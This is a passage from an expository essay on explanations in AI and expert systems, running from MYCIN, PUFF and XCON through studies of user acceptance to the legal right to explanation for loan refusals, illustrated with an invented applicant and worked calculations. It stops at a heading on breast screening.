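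Some of the reasons had nothing to do with users. Two of the project's infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford, and it was hard to find money to extend the program's medical knowledge. The builders had also become more interested in correcting MYCIN's design in a new program. They stopped active work on MYCIN in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its knowledge badly out of date.

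*Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the same book, describes the builders' original belief in a "better mousetrap". They had thought that if they built a high-performance program for an important problem, others would adopt it, but they came to consider this naive. The chapter cites the physicians' survey as confirming that explanations are necessary for acceptance, and adds that doctors have to take responsibility for a treatment and may be legally negligent if they don't understand the alternatives.

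MYCIN's history is weaker evidence against explanations than it might seem, because nobody offered the program to doctors on the wards, so they never rejected it. Still, even people who believed strongly in explanations did not expect them to make up for an hour at a terminal. The builders also thought MYCIN's explanations were too narrow for a physician to see quickly why it reasoned as it did. Better explanations might have made the program more attractive, but they would not have shortened the consultation.

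The builders continued their research on explanation, but for their next medical program, ONCOCIN, they first chose a task that would fit into a doctor's day. ONCOCIN helps doctors treat cancer patients according to the detailed plans of research studies. The doctor spends five to seven minutes entering the patient's results on a screen that looks like the paper form it replaces. The program then proposes a treatment, which the doctor accepts or changes. Stanford's cancer clinic began using it on a limited scale in May 1981.

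### Two programs in regular use

PUFF interprets breathing tests. Its builders took MYCIN's reasoning program and explanation facility and replaced the rules about infections with rules about the lungs. Aikins, Kunz and colleagues (1983) report in *PUFF* that Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco had used the system since 1979, on more than 4,000 cases. A lung specialist checked each report and could edit it before a physician signed it. About 85% of the reports needed no changes. Most changes to the others added a comparison with the patient's previous tests, which PUFF's rules did not cover.

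The research version of PUFF held a conversation with its user, as MYCIN did. The hospital used a version that needed no conversation and printed the measurements, a statement of what they indicated, and a diagnosis. One report, on a 69-year-old woman, gives a diagnosis of emphysema, a disease that damages the air sacs of the lungs. It cites obstructed airways, a high total lung capacity and a low diffusing capacity, which measures how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood. The specialist could check these findings against the figures printed above them, which put the woman's total lung capacity at 130% of the predicted value and her diffusing capacity at 72%.

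Aikins and colleagues give four reasons why the staff readily accepted PUFF:

- Its interpretations were consistently accurate.
- Its explanations were detailed enough to give users confidence in correct diagnoses and to help them recognise and change incorrect ones.
- It took less of the physician's time than analysing the tests and dictating a report.
- It fitted the laboratory's routine and required very little extra work from the technicians.

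This judgement comes from the people who built the program, and they had no version without explanations to compare it with. But it is plausible that the explanation helped, and it took the reader a few seconds to read.

XCON, originally called R1, checked customers' orders for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers could choose from hundreds of components, so nearly every computer Digital sold was different, and each order had to be checked to see whether its parts would make a complete machine. XCON added any missing parts and produced diagrams showing how the 90 or so components fitted together. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes how Digital tested it. Six experts examined its output for 50 recent orders, spending eight hours on the first, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Only two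 involved details that the company's human configurers normally worked out.

Digital began using the program regularly in January 1980. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university lecture page, reports that by 1986 the program had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy, and that it saved $25 million a year.

Digital's experts judged XCON's configurations, not the reasoning behind them. A diagram shows the whole configuration, so an expert who knows the components can see whether a circuit board has the space it needs without knowing which rule put it there. XCON's success did involve a great deal of explaining by people. McDermott writes that more effort went into helping Digital's staff understand why AI methods suited the task, and why they demanded a new attitude to programming, than into the AI itself.

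### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Doctors in eight British hospitals used the Leeds program for abdominal pain even though it gave them probabilities and no reasons.

| Program | What the user received | What using it involved | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Advice, with answers to WHY and HOW | Up to an hour at a terminal | Never routine |
| Leeds program | A probability for each diagnosis | Filling in a form and running the program | Wide use in a large trial |
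| PUFF | A diagnosis and the findings behind it | Checking a printed report | Over 4,000 cases by 1983 |
| XCON | Diagrams of the complete computer | Following the diagrams | 80,000 orders by 1986 |

Doctors used the Leeds program even though it did not explain its advice, although the researchers were encouraging them to use it. XCON's test suggests that a company, too, can adopt a system because its answers are good. MYCIN gave good advice and could explain it, but that was not enough to get it adopted. The four programs differ in subject, users and cost, so we cannot tell from them how much explanations contribute when other things are equal. The most obvious difference is that PUFF and XCON took over tedious work that somebody had to do anyway, while MYCIN would have added to the doctor's work.

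It also matters who decides whether to use the system. Digital could pay six experts to test XCON before introducing it in its factories. A doctor deciding whether to consult MYCIN about tonight's patient has no such test to rely on, and might reasonably want to see some reasoning first. At one point, *Major Lessons from This Work* says only that "initial acceptance" depends on users' understanding the advice. This narrower claim is easier to believe than the general claim that explanations are necessary, because users could later come to rely on a good record. No one tested the narrower claim on any of these programs, and the builders admitted that they could not prove explanations made a difference without a controlled study in a clinic.

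*The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* (1996) remarks that ever since MYCIN, other developers had assumed that all knowledge-based systems needed explanations, without a theory of why anyone would use the explanations.

### Which explanations persuade

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) tested experimentally whether people accept advice more readily when it is explained. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing, which explained them with rule traces, justifications or strategic explanations. For example, if such a system concluded that a company had set aside too little money for unpaid bills, a justification might be that customers are less likely to pay a bill the longer it is overdue.

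Ye and Johnson found that explanations could make the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and that justification changed their attitudes most. This is evidence that the reasons MYCIN lacked matter to users as well as to students. However, the study included only 20 people and used a simulated system, and the auditors were not risking their reputations on the answers.

The result fits the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's theory of argument, which Gregor and Benbasat use in their review of the research, *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999). Toulmin analysed an argument as a claim, the facts offered for it, a principle that connects the facts to the claim, and backing for that principle. MYCIN's steroids rule is such a principle, and its backing is the effect of steroids on the immune response. A rule trace omits the backing, so it gives a doctor who doubts the rule no reason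 to accept it. Gregor and Benbasat expect explanations with adequate justification to produce more trust, agreement and acceptance.

They also found that people consult explanations only when something about the advice seems wrong, when they want to learn, or when they need a particular piece of knowledge to continue. People will not bother if it takes too much effort. *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, a dissertation, found that having to press even a single key may affect whether a user looks at an explanation. Gregor and Benbasat therefore recommend showing explanations automatically, as PUFF's reports did, if they don't get in the way.

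In a more worrying result from the dissertation, users who received justifications also rated the system higher on qualities that the justifications had not changed, such as ease of use. A good explanation seems to improve people's general impression of a system. If so, a hospital that surveys its staff after adding explanations could see higher ratings for qualities that have not changed.

Darlington writes in *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems* (2008) that research consistently shows that users are more likely to follow an expert system's recommendations when explanations are available, which is a stronger claim than the studies above support. Darlington's summary of how experts and novices differ is more useful. Experts tend to prefer rule traces and use them to resolve disagreements with the system, while novices are more likely to use explanations to learn.

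### Planners who liked the explanations

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) did not find that people accepted advice more readily when it was explained. The experiment tested a system that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan. The 16 participants were 12 ward managers or their assistants, who draw up such plans, and four nurses. Each participant accepted or declined six suggestions with explanations and six without, in random order. A typical suggestion was to give a nurse the day off instead of an early shift, and a typical explanation was "reduction of overstaffing".

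| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of six | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decisions, out of seven | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |

Neither acceptance nor confidence changed significantly. Yet of 49 interview remarks about the explanations, 32 were positive and four negative, and several participants said that the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. Their behaviour did not match what they said, which is a good reason for caution about the 1981 survey, which only asked physicians what they wanted.

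Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the participants looked. When explanations were on the screen, participants spent a larger share of their time on the advice and a smaller share on the shift plan, where they could have checked each suggestion. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations replaced checking and served mainly as reassurance. They may be right, but the plan's share could also have fallen because the extra text took time to read. The study found no reliable change in the number of seconds people spent on the plan. If the explanations had reassured people a great deal, acceptance should also have risen.

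The explanations themselves may account for the result. "Reduction of overstaffing" states the goal of a change but gives the planner no figures to check, and three participants did not notice the explanations. Ye and Johnson's auditors had fuller arguments to consider. The planners could also judge a suggestion by looking at the plan, while Ye and Johnson expected their findings to hold where people cannot easily verify a decision. Explanations may be most persuasive when people have few other ways to judge a decision. But both studies were small and their tasks were very different, and with 16 participants Rollwagen and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect.

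Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from working AI systems. About half of the purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues consider the practical value of these explanation methods unproven, although many researchers have proposed that explanations will give clinicians appropriate trust in AI and so lead hospitals to adopt it. In 58 of the studies, the explanations showed which data had mattered most to the system, and 36 of those studies offered no other type of explanation. These studies therefore provide much less evidence about justifications, the type that worked best with the auditors.

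### When more acceptance is an improvement

If a hospital finds an explanation that does persuade doctors to accept advice, whether patients benefit depends on how good the advice is compared with the doctors' own decisions.

Take yes-or-no decisions in which the system is right with probability a and the user, deciding alone, with probability u. They disagree only when exactly one of them is right. Now add an explanation that wins the user over in an extra share s of these disagreements, regardless of who is right. The user gains a correct decision each time the system was right and loses one each time the system was wrong. As a share of all cases, those in which only the system is right exceed those in which only the user is right by a − u, so

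change in accuracy = s × (a − u)

The table applies this to 1,000 cases, assuming the system is 90% accurate and its explanation persuades the user in an extra 30% of disagreements.

| User's own accuracy | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|
| 80% | 30 more |
| 90% | None |
| 95% | 15 fewer |

Acceptance rises by the same 30 percentage points in all three rows. This benefits a junior doctor who is less accurate than the system, but not an expert who is equally accurate. Anyone who promotes explanations as a way to get experts to accept an equally accurate system therefore needs to show that the explanations do more than increase acceptance.

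Explanations need to persuade people more often when the system is right than when it is wrong. Suppose again that an expert and a system disagree on 180 cases, and each is right in 90. With one explanation, the expert switches to the system's answer in 45 of the cases where the system is right and 18 of those where it is wrong, a net gain of 27 correct decisions. With a more persuasive explanation, the expert switches in 45 cases of each kind, and there is no net gain. The second explanation would still score higher on a test of acceptance, with 90 changes of mind against 63.

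Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using an acceptance rate or a survey of trust. PUFF's 85% is also an acceptance rate, and it would measure accuracy only if the specialists noticed every mistake. To find out whether trust in a system is warranted, researchers have to know which advice was right, and count how often people accepted right and wrong advice separately. Rollwagen and colleagues counted how many suggestions people accepted but not how many of those they should have accepted, so even a large rise would not have shown that the wards got better plans.

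The distinction affects what designers choose to show. In another part of the nurse-scheduling study, participants used forecasts of how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. Some versions included a shaded band around the forecast that was wider on less certain days. Average confidence was 5.00 out of seven without the band and 3.94 with it. A designer who wanted users to feel confident would remove the band, even though the forecasts would be just as uncertain without it. But many participants misread the band, taking its highest point instead of its widest as the day of greatest uncertainty, so their lower confidence was not a sign of better judgement. An effective display would have lowered their confidence only for the uncertain days.

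## Reasons owed to the people a decision affects

A ward manager can decline a scheduling system's suggestion, but the nurse whose shift it changes may have no say. Someone may likewise have no say when a bank refuses them a loan, or a government office stops their benefit, on a system's advice. Even if the system is right more often than any human official, that person may need to know its reasons in order to correct wrong information, dispute how the decision-maker reasoned from correct information, or find out what to change before applying again.

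### One refused loan

Rosa, an invented applicant, is a nurse who asks her bank for a car loan. The bank scores each applicant and lends to anyone who reaches 500:

score = 500 + 2 × income − 4 × debt − 30 × missed payments + 6 × years in current job

Income and debt are in thousands of dollars, and missed payments are counted over the past two years. Rosa earns $40,000, owes $18,000, has missed two payments and has worked at her hospital for four years. Her score is 500 + 80 − 72 − 60 + 24 = 472, so the bank refuses.

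Even if the score predicts repayment better than the bank's loan officers do, a letter telling Rosa so would give her nothing to act on. The table shows information she could use.

| Rosa's purpose | What the bank has to tell her | What she could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct wrong data | It counted two missed payments, reported by a credit agency | Show that one of them belongs to a customer with a similar name, which raises her score to 502 |
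| Dispute the reasoning | It counts years with the present employer because people who change jobs often are likelier to fall behind | Argue that she has been a nurse for 12 years without a break; counting all 12 would raise her score to 520 |
| Know what to change | It would have approved her with $7,000 less debt | Pay off that much before she reapplies |

Rosa only has to see the data to correct the record, but she needs the bank's justification for the rule about jobs to dispute it, and the formula doesn't contain that. If the bank answered that nurses who change hospitals also fall behind more often, Rosa would lose the argument, but she would have had a chance to make it.

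### How to compute a counterfactual

The statement about debt is a counterfactual, which describes a change to the application that would have changed the decision. Rosa is 28 points short, and each $1,000 of debt costs her four points:

reduction in debt = (500 − 472) / 4 = 7, or $7,000

The same calculation shows that $14,000 more income would also have been enough. So would a combination, such as $4,000 less debt and $6,000 more income.

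If the bank used a black-box system, it could find the debt at which the decision changes by trial. It would have no formula to rearrange, so it would rerun the system with different debts and everything else unchanged. Suppose the system refuses Rosa at $18,000 and approves her at $10,000. The bank tries $14,000, halfway between, and the system refuses. It also refuses at $12,000 but approves at $11,000. The bank can keep halving the gap until it has located the dividing line as precisely as it likes.

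This search assumes that the answer changes only once as the debt falls. Lazar (2022) points out in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that machine-learning models often contain surprising jumps and reversals. A model might approve Rosa at $11,000 and refuse her at $9,000, so the bank should test lower debts too before it gives her a target.

When several items could change, the program needs a way to decide which change is smallest. One method divides each change by the amount that applicants typically differ on that item. If debts typically differ by $10,000 and incomes by $28,000, a $7,000 change in debt has a size of 0.7 and a $14,000 change in income has a size of 0.5. The program would therefore report that Rosa needed $14,000 more income. Rosa can't use that explanation, because she is a nurse on a fixed pay scale.

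In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) notes that one mortgage applicant may find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move to another postcode, while another may find the opposite. He concludes that decision-makers should offer several realistic options and let people choose, though he is unsure whether this is practical.

A counterfactual can also serve one purpose while undermining another. If the bank tells Rosa only about her debt, she may spend a year paying off $7,000 when a phone call about the wrongly recorded missed payment would have got her the loan. Paying off the debt also doesn't guarantee approval next time, because the bank may have changed its model by then.

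### Appeals as a way to better decisions

One argument for giving Rosa reasons is that it leads to more correct decisions. Buijsman argues that people who know the reasons for a decision can get mistakes corrected, and that their complaints help the decision-maker improve the system. On this argument, contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision) is valuable because of its results.

People can sometimes correct a mistaken decision once they know the general rule behind it, as happened with Australia's Robodebt system. To find people who had been overpaid benefits, the system estimated each recipient's fortnightly income by spreading their annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. The system could then demand repayment of benefits that the person had rightly received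 while out of work. According to *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022), once campaigns had publicised this method, people could correct mistaken notices without a detailed account of their own case.

Robodebt was inaccurate, so it doesn't show that an accurate system needs to give reasons. But accuracy is particularly hard for lenders to prove, because a bank finds out which borrowers default but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Lazar makes a similar point about courts that detain defendants before trial on an algorithm's recommendation, since nobody can find out what those defendants would have done if released. An appeal is one of the few ways to discover a wrongful refusal.

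Appeals are one-sided, however. People who get loans they will be unable to repay do not complain. Suppose a bank can choose between an opaque system that makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 applications and an explained one that makes 600, and that half of each system's mistakes are wrongful refusals. If 10% of wrongly refused applicants win their appeals without reasons and 40% win with them, the mistakes that remain are:

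opaque system: 500 − 10% × 250 = 475

explained system: 600 − 40% × 300 = 480

The opaque system still does slightly better. If 60% won with reasons, the explained system would leave 420 mistakes and do better. These figures also ignore the correct refusals that some appeals will overturn. The argument that contestability produces better results therefore depends on how well a particular appeals process works, and it could fail if the opaque system is accurate enough.

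### Reasons as something people are due

Other arguments would still hold if that one failed, because they claim that decision-makers owe people reasons even when giving them corrects no mistakes. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh begins with cases such as the Washington, D.C. school system, which introduced a secret and complex model in 2009 to rate its teachers. The ratings contributed to decisions to fire some teachers, who could find nobody able to explain why.

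She argues that such treatment denies people "informed self-advocacy", the ability to have a say in the rules, plan their conduct by them, and hold decision-makers to account when they apply the rules wrongly or unfairly. Her argument covers only institutions with unequal power that people cannot reasonably avoid, including private ones that control important goods. To establish a right to explanation, she has to show that self-advocacy matters a great deal, that it requires explanations, and that decision-makers can provide them without too great a burden.

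Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need explanations, and not just evidence. Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs for which he was qualified and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint alleging that the employers had used the tests to discriminate. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. They might know their score and still not see that the test was objectionable, unless the employer had to say why it thought the test was relevant to the job.

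To limit the cost, she would have decision-makers describe their rules in general terms rather than give each person an account of every calculation. They would also say why the rules are appropriate and provide free experts to help people use this information. Welfare caseworkers used to provide this help in Indiana. When the state tried automating its eligibility process, people received notices accusing them of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call to find out which document or signature was missing.

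Vredenburgh would also let an institution make decisions with a complex algorithm and explain them with simpler rules that approximate it. This is the weakest part of her proposal. If the simple rules match the algorithm for 95 of every 100 applicants, the other five get reasons that did not produce their decisions, and may waste an appeal contesting those reasons. She demands more of institutions that impose harms or control things people are entitled to. For them, the right to explanation would forbid opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to meet the rules.

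Vaassen argues that an opaque system can undermine people's autonomy, their ability to shape their lives according to their own goals, even if it never makes a mistake. He imagines GOV-1, a system that selects candidates for government jobs better than any person or rival program could. It is unbiased, the government answers for its mistakes, and anyone can have their application considered again by other means. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire, so a student who wants a government career can't tell whether to take an extra mathematics course or join an exchange programme.

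GOV-1 is a good counterexample to the view that accuracy, fairness and a right of appeal are enough. But the student needs to know what counts before applying, and a published guide to the criteria could provide that. Vaassen's account allows for this. He wants people to know which changes to an application reliably change the result, and researchers can often find that out by testing a system from outside. His argument gives less support to a letter explaining one refusal, unless the person can apply again.

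Seth Lazar, also a philosopher, argues that people who hold power over others, by making and enforcing the rules they live under, need more than good results. They must also follow proper procedures and have the right to govern, and reasonably competent citizens must be able to check both. He gives the example of a town that uses a secret system to appoint 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. When a constable orders someone to pick up litter, neither of them can show that the order has any authority, so Lazar argues that it has none.

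Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, and that these explanations should usually cover a whole system of decisions. If the bank was justified in refusing Rosa, she may have no complaint, but the public could still object that the bank used data it should not have used. Lazar replies to those who put accuracy first that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

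Lazar also explains why accuracy seems a more persuasive standard in medicine. Researchers can test a treatment in trials, and patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, who also want them to recover. A bank can't run such a trial on its prediction about a person it has refused, and its interests differ from Rosa's. So a reader could accept London's argument about diagnosis but reject it for loans and benefits.

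In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) argues that the same preference for accuracy can fail patients in another way, because doctors who cannot explain a decision give less effective and less respectful care, however reliable the system. He allows black boxes for patients in dire straits, and as a "co-pilot" whose answers the doctor can confirm independently, like a spellchecker's. His claim is easy to accept when a patient has to choose between treatments, since reasons help the patient decide whether to consent. But his exception for dire straits suggests that he, too, would put the outcome first when a life depends on it.

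Some philosophers doubt that there is any general right to an explanation. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*. The objection about targeting has some force against the arguments above, because a guide for future applicants, a public account of a system and a conversation with a patient are very different. A law that requires "an explanation" without saying who it is for or what purpose it serves could fail to secure any of them.

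### Whether published error rates are enough

A bank could try to address these arguments without explaining any single decision. Michele Loi and colleagues proposed in 2021 that organisations publish what a system is for, how its designers turned that aim into something measurable, and how well it performs. In 2024, Buijsman proposed a similar scheme that includes the system's biases and how well human oversight and appeals work. Publishing this information would tell Rosa a good deal about the bank and meet much of Lazar's demand.

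Buijsman now thinks such schemes are incomplete. They let people object to a system as a whole, but a system can be acceptable overall and still be wrong about one person. If the bank found that four in every 100 of its refusals were mistaken and published the figure, Rosa still could not tell whether hers was mistaken.

The bank might instead offer Rosa a fresh review by a loan officer. That would help if the system had overlooked something on her form. But an officer using the same credit record would count the same two missed payments, and one applying the same rule about jobs would also give her credit for only four years. Rosa needs to know what the bank relied on before she can tell the officer what to recheck.

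Buijsman also considers a scheme by Henin and Le Métayer (2021), in which people propose a different dividing line between approval and refusal and test it against the system's own. He objects that nobody knows where an opaque system draws its line, so it is hard to show why the alternative is better. His objection is only partly convincing, because the bank could check its past loans to see whether years in a profession predict repayment better than years with one employer, without understanding the rest of its model. But Rosa would not think to propose that test unless the bank had told her that it counts years with one employer.

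### The law in December 2026

American and European law both require more than published error rates. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons. The lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, and must either give the reasons or explain how to request them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons and doesn't allow them to say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Vredenburgh contrasts this duty, which covers every refusal, with American discrimination law, which requires employers to explain a hiring practice only once there is evidence of discrimination.

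The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways to identify the principal reasons from a score. In one, the lender compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose they averaged 85 points for income, −60 for debt, −45 for missed payments and 25 for years in their job, which makes 505 with the starting 500. Rosa is 15 points below them on missed payments, 12 on debt, five on income and one on years in her job, so the letter would name missed payments and debt.

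The commentary requires the lender to disclose the factors it actually scored, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repayment. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Rosa would learn enough to check her missed payments, and a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, entitles her to a free copy of the credit report the bank used. She would not learn that $7,000 less debt would have been enough, or why the bank considers how long she has worked at one hospital.

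In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules against many lenders, said in a circular that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying its algorithm is too complex to explain. The circular also warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them. A second circular, in 2023, told lenders not to tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form if it wasn't the real reason. The bureau can withdraw such guidance, as it did with 67 documents in a single notice in May 2025, so a lender should confirm that a circular still stands before relying on it. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, and does not depend on the circulars.

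The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that scholars long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Vaassen thought in 2022 that it did not.

The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and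 intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does.

The judgment also limits companies' use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that claims this protection must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Vaassen had feared that applicants would have to prove, in each case, that an explanation would reveal no secrets.

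He had also worried that a company could avoid the GDPR right, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, by giving an employee a token part in the decision. The Court had narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to offer a contract.

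The EU AI Act's *Article 86* goes further, because it applies even when a person makes the final decision. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). Article 86 does not cover most diagnostic systems, because the Act classifies them as high-risk through its rules on products such as medical devices, not through Annex III.

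| Law | Decisions covered | What Rosa could learn |
|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit, with or without an algorithm | Missed payments and debt were the main reasons |
| GDPR, after the 2025 judgment | Automated decisions, including scores on which lenders draw strongly | How the bank used her data, and perhaps that $7,000 less debt would have changed the result |
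| Article 86 of the AI Act | Decisions based on a listed high-risk system | What part the score played, and the main elements of the refusal |

The starting date of Article 86 of the EU AI Act is still 2 August 2026, but the article's present effect is uncertain. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amended EU AI Act's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date. An unofficial list of the amendments, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, doesn't mention Article 86.

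However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that came into use before those sections apply, unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, that exemption covers every such system in use in December 2026. A bank could therefore argue that it owes Rosa nothing under Article 86 yet. She could reply that the EU would have postponed Article 86 by name if it had meant to. For systems intended for public authorities, such as a benefits office, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest.

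None of these laws lets a lender withhold reasons just because its system is accurate. Rosa would be entitled to reasons even if the refusal was correct. The laws don't ban opaque systems as such, but a lender that uses one must be able to get true reasons from it.

These laws differ more in what Rosa can do next. Under the GDPR, people subject to a permitted automated decision can generally ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles Rosa to reasons but not to have the bank reconsider, and Article 86 creates no appeal of its own. Vredenburgh warns that people who learn why the state denied them a benefit cannot get the decision overturned if there is no appeals process, and that an appeals process does little for people who don't know whether they have grounds to appeal.

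## How much explanation each use needs

The law entitles people like Rosa to reasons, but it leaves most choices about explanation to the organisations that build and buy AI systems. A hospital with a diagnostic system has to decide whether its doctors should read an explanation for every patient, for some patients or for none. Reading explanations takes time doctors could spend on other work, so the hospital needs a way to judge when it is worthwhile.

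### The value of explaining one case

For a single decision, a rough rule is:

value of explaining = cost of an error × gain in final accuracy − cost of reading

Final accuracy is again the share of right decisions once a person has responded to the advice.

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, an error costs $1,000, and reading an explanation takes $6 worth of a doctor's time. The explanation lets doctors catch 30 more of every 100 wrong answers, and they follow right answers as often as before. Final accuracy therefore rises by three percentage points (10% × 30%). On average, the explanation prevents $30 of harm per case and costs $6 to read, a net gain of $24. The table repeats the calculation for a more accurate system.

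| System's accuracy | Cost of an error | Errors prevented per 1,000 cases | Value per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1,000 | 30 | $24 gain |
| 99% | $1,000 | 3 | $3 loss |
| 99% | $10,000 | 3 | $24 gain |

Reading the explanations saves money only if an error costs more than $2,000 with the 99% accurate system, or more than $200 with the 90% accurate one. A hospital therefore can't tell from a system's accuracy alone whether its doctors should read explanations.

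Catching 30 more errors in every 100 is optimistic, given how little most explanations have helped in experiments. In Palod and colleagues' study, arguments for and against an answer helped people catch about seven more errors in every 100, which could have been chance. An increase that small would make the explanation in the first row worth only $1. The explanation might also make doctors overrule more right answers. If they overruled two more in every 100, they would lose 18 right decisions per 1,000 cases, and the gain would shrink from $24 to $6. If they overruled four more, they would lose 36 right decisions and gain only 30, so the explanation would do harm even if reading it were free.

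But doctors don't have to read an explanation every time. Suppose the 99% accurate system reports how confident it is, and the 100 least confident answers in every 1,000 include six of the ten errors. Doctors who read explanations only for those 100 cases would catch 1.8 more errors on average, saving $1,800 at a cost of $600. If they read all 1,000, they would save $3,000 at a cost of $6,000. Showing explanations only for doubtful cases can turn a loss into a gain if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong, which developers can test on past cases.

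### What the rule leaves out

The rule doesn't include the cost of building the explanation facility. If a hospital pays $240,000 for one that is worth $24 a case, it needs 10,000 cases to recover the money. Swartout's XPLAIN required a causal model of its subject, so its cost would have been hard to justify for a rarely used program.

The rule also leaves out the value of fixing the system. If an explanation leads developers to a fault that would have caused 50 more errors at $1,000 each, fixing it saves $50,000, not counting the case in which someone noticed the problem. People can also learn from explanations and later make better decisions without the system's help.

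Finally, the result depends heavily on whose losses the calculation includes. If Rosa's bank wrongly refuses her a loan, it may lose a few hundred dollars in interest, while she may lose a job that she can't reach without a car. Even if the bank counted her loss, the rule would give no value to explaining a correct refusal, though she has a claim to reasons then too. A negative result therefore doesn't prove that a use needs no explanation.

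### Questions that set the depth

Explanations also differ in depth. Some only trace the steps, while others also give the strategy behind those steps and the reasons they are sound. Each part of the rule raises a question to consider before choosing a depth.

The first term is the harm an error would do. The gain in accuracy depends on who reads the explanation, because a specialist and a patient can use different information. Kass and Finin (1988), in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, point out that every explanation rests on assumptions about what its reader knows. The gain also depends on whether the reader can check the answer in another way, since an explanation adds little when an easy test will settle the matter. The last term is the effort of reading the explanation, which depends on how much time the reader has.

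A further question, which the rule leaves out, is whether anyone may contest the decision. If someone may, that person needs reasons regardless of the other answers.

### Collision alerts in aircraft

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) detects nearby aircraft and works independently of air traffic control. It is conventional software, not a model that learned from data, but it shows how having almost no time limits explanation. Learn ATC's *TCAS Resolution Advisory and Safety Alerts* describes two levels of warning. A traffic advisory, "Traffic, traffic", tells the pilots to look for another aircraft without changing course. If TCAS calculates that the aircraft are going to collide, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb".

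Pilots then have five seconds to begin the manoeuvre, according to *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, which describes a way to check their responses against radar recordings. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes official guidance that a delay could greatly reduce or eliminate the protection. Suppose that reading a reason delayed pilots enough to cause one collision in every 1,000 alerts. To be worth showing, the reason would have to prevent more collisions than that by exposing bad advice, which is hard to believe when pilots have no time to investigate.

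A newer version of TCAS made an instruction clearer without adding a reason. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, it replaced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off" so that pilots would know at once to reduce their rate of climb or descent.

Pilots can still learn how the system works before they fly, and the FAA publishes a booklet for that purpose. The traffic advisory also serves partly as an explanation, because a crew that has just heard "Traffic, traffic" already knows why the next instruction is to climb. After the flight, investigators can study the recordings for as long as they like.

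### An AI reader in breast screening

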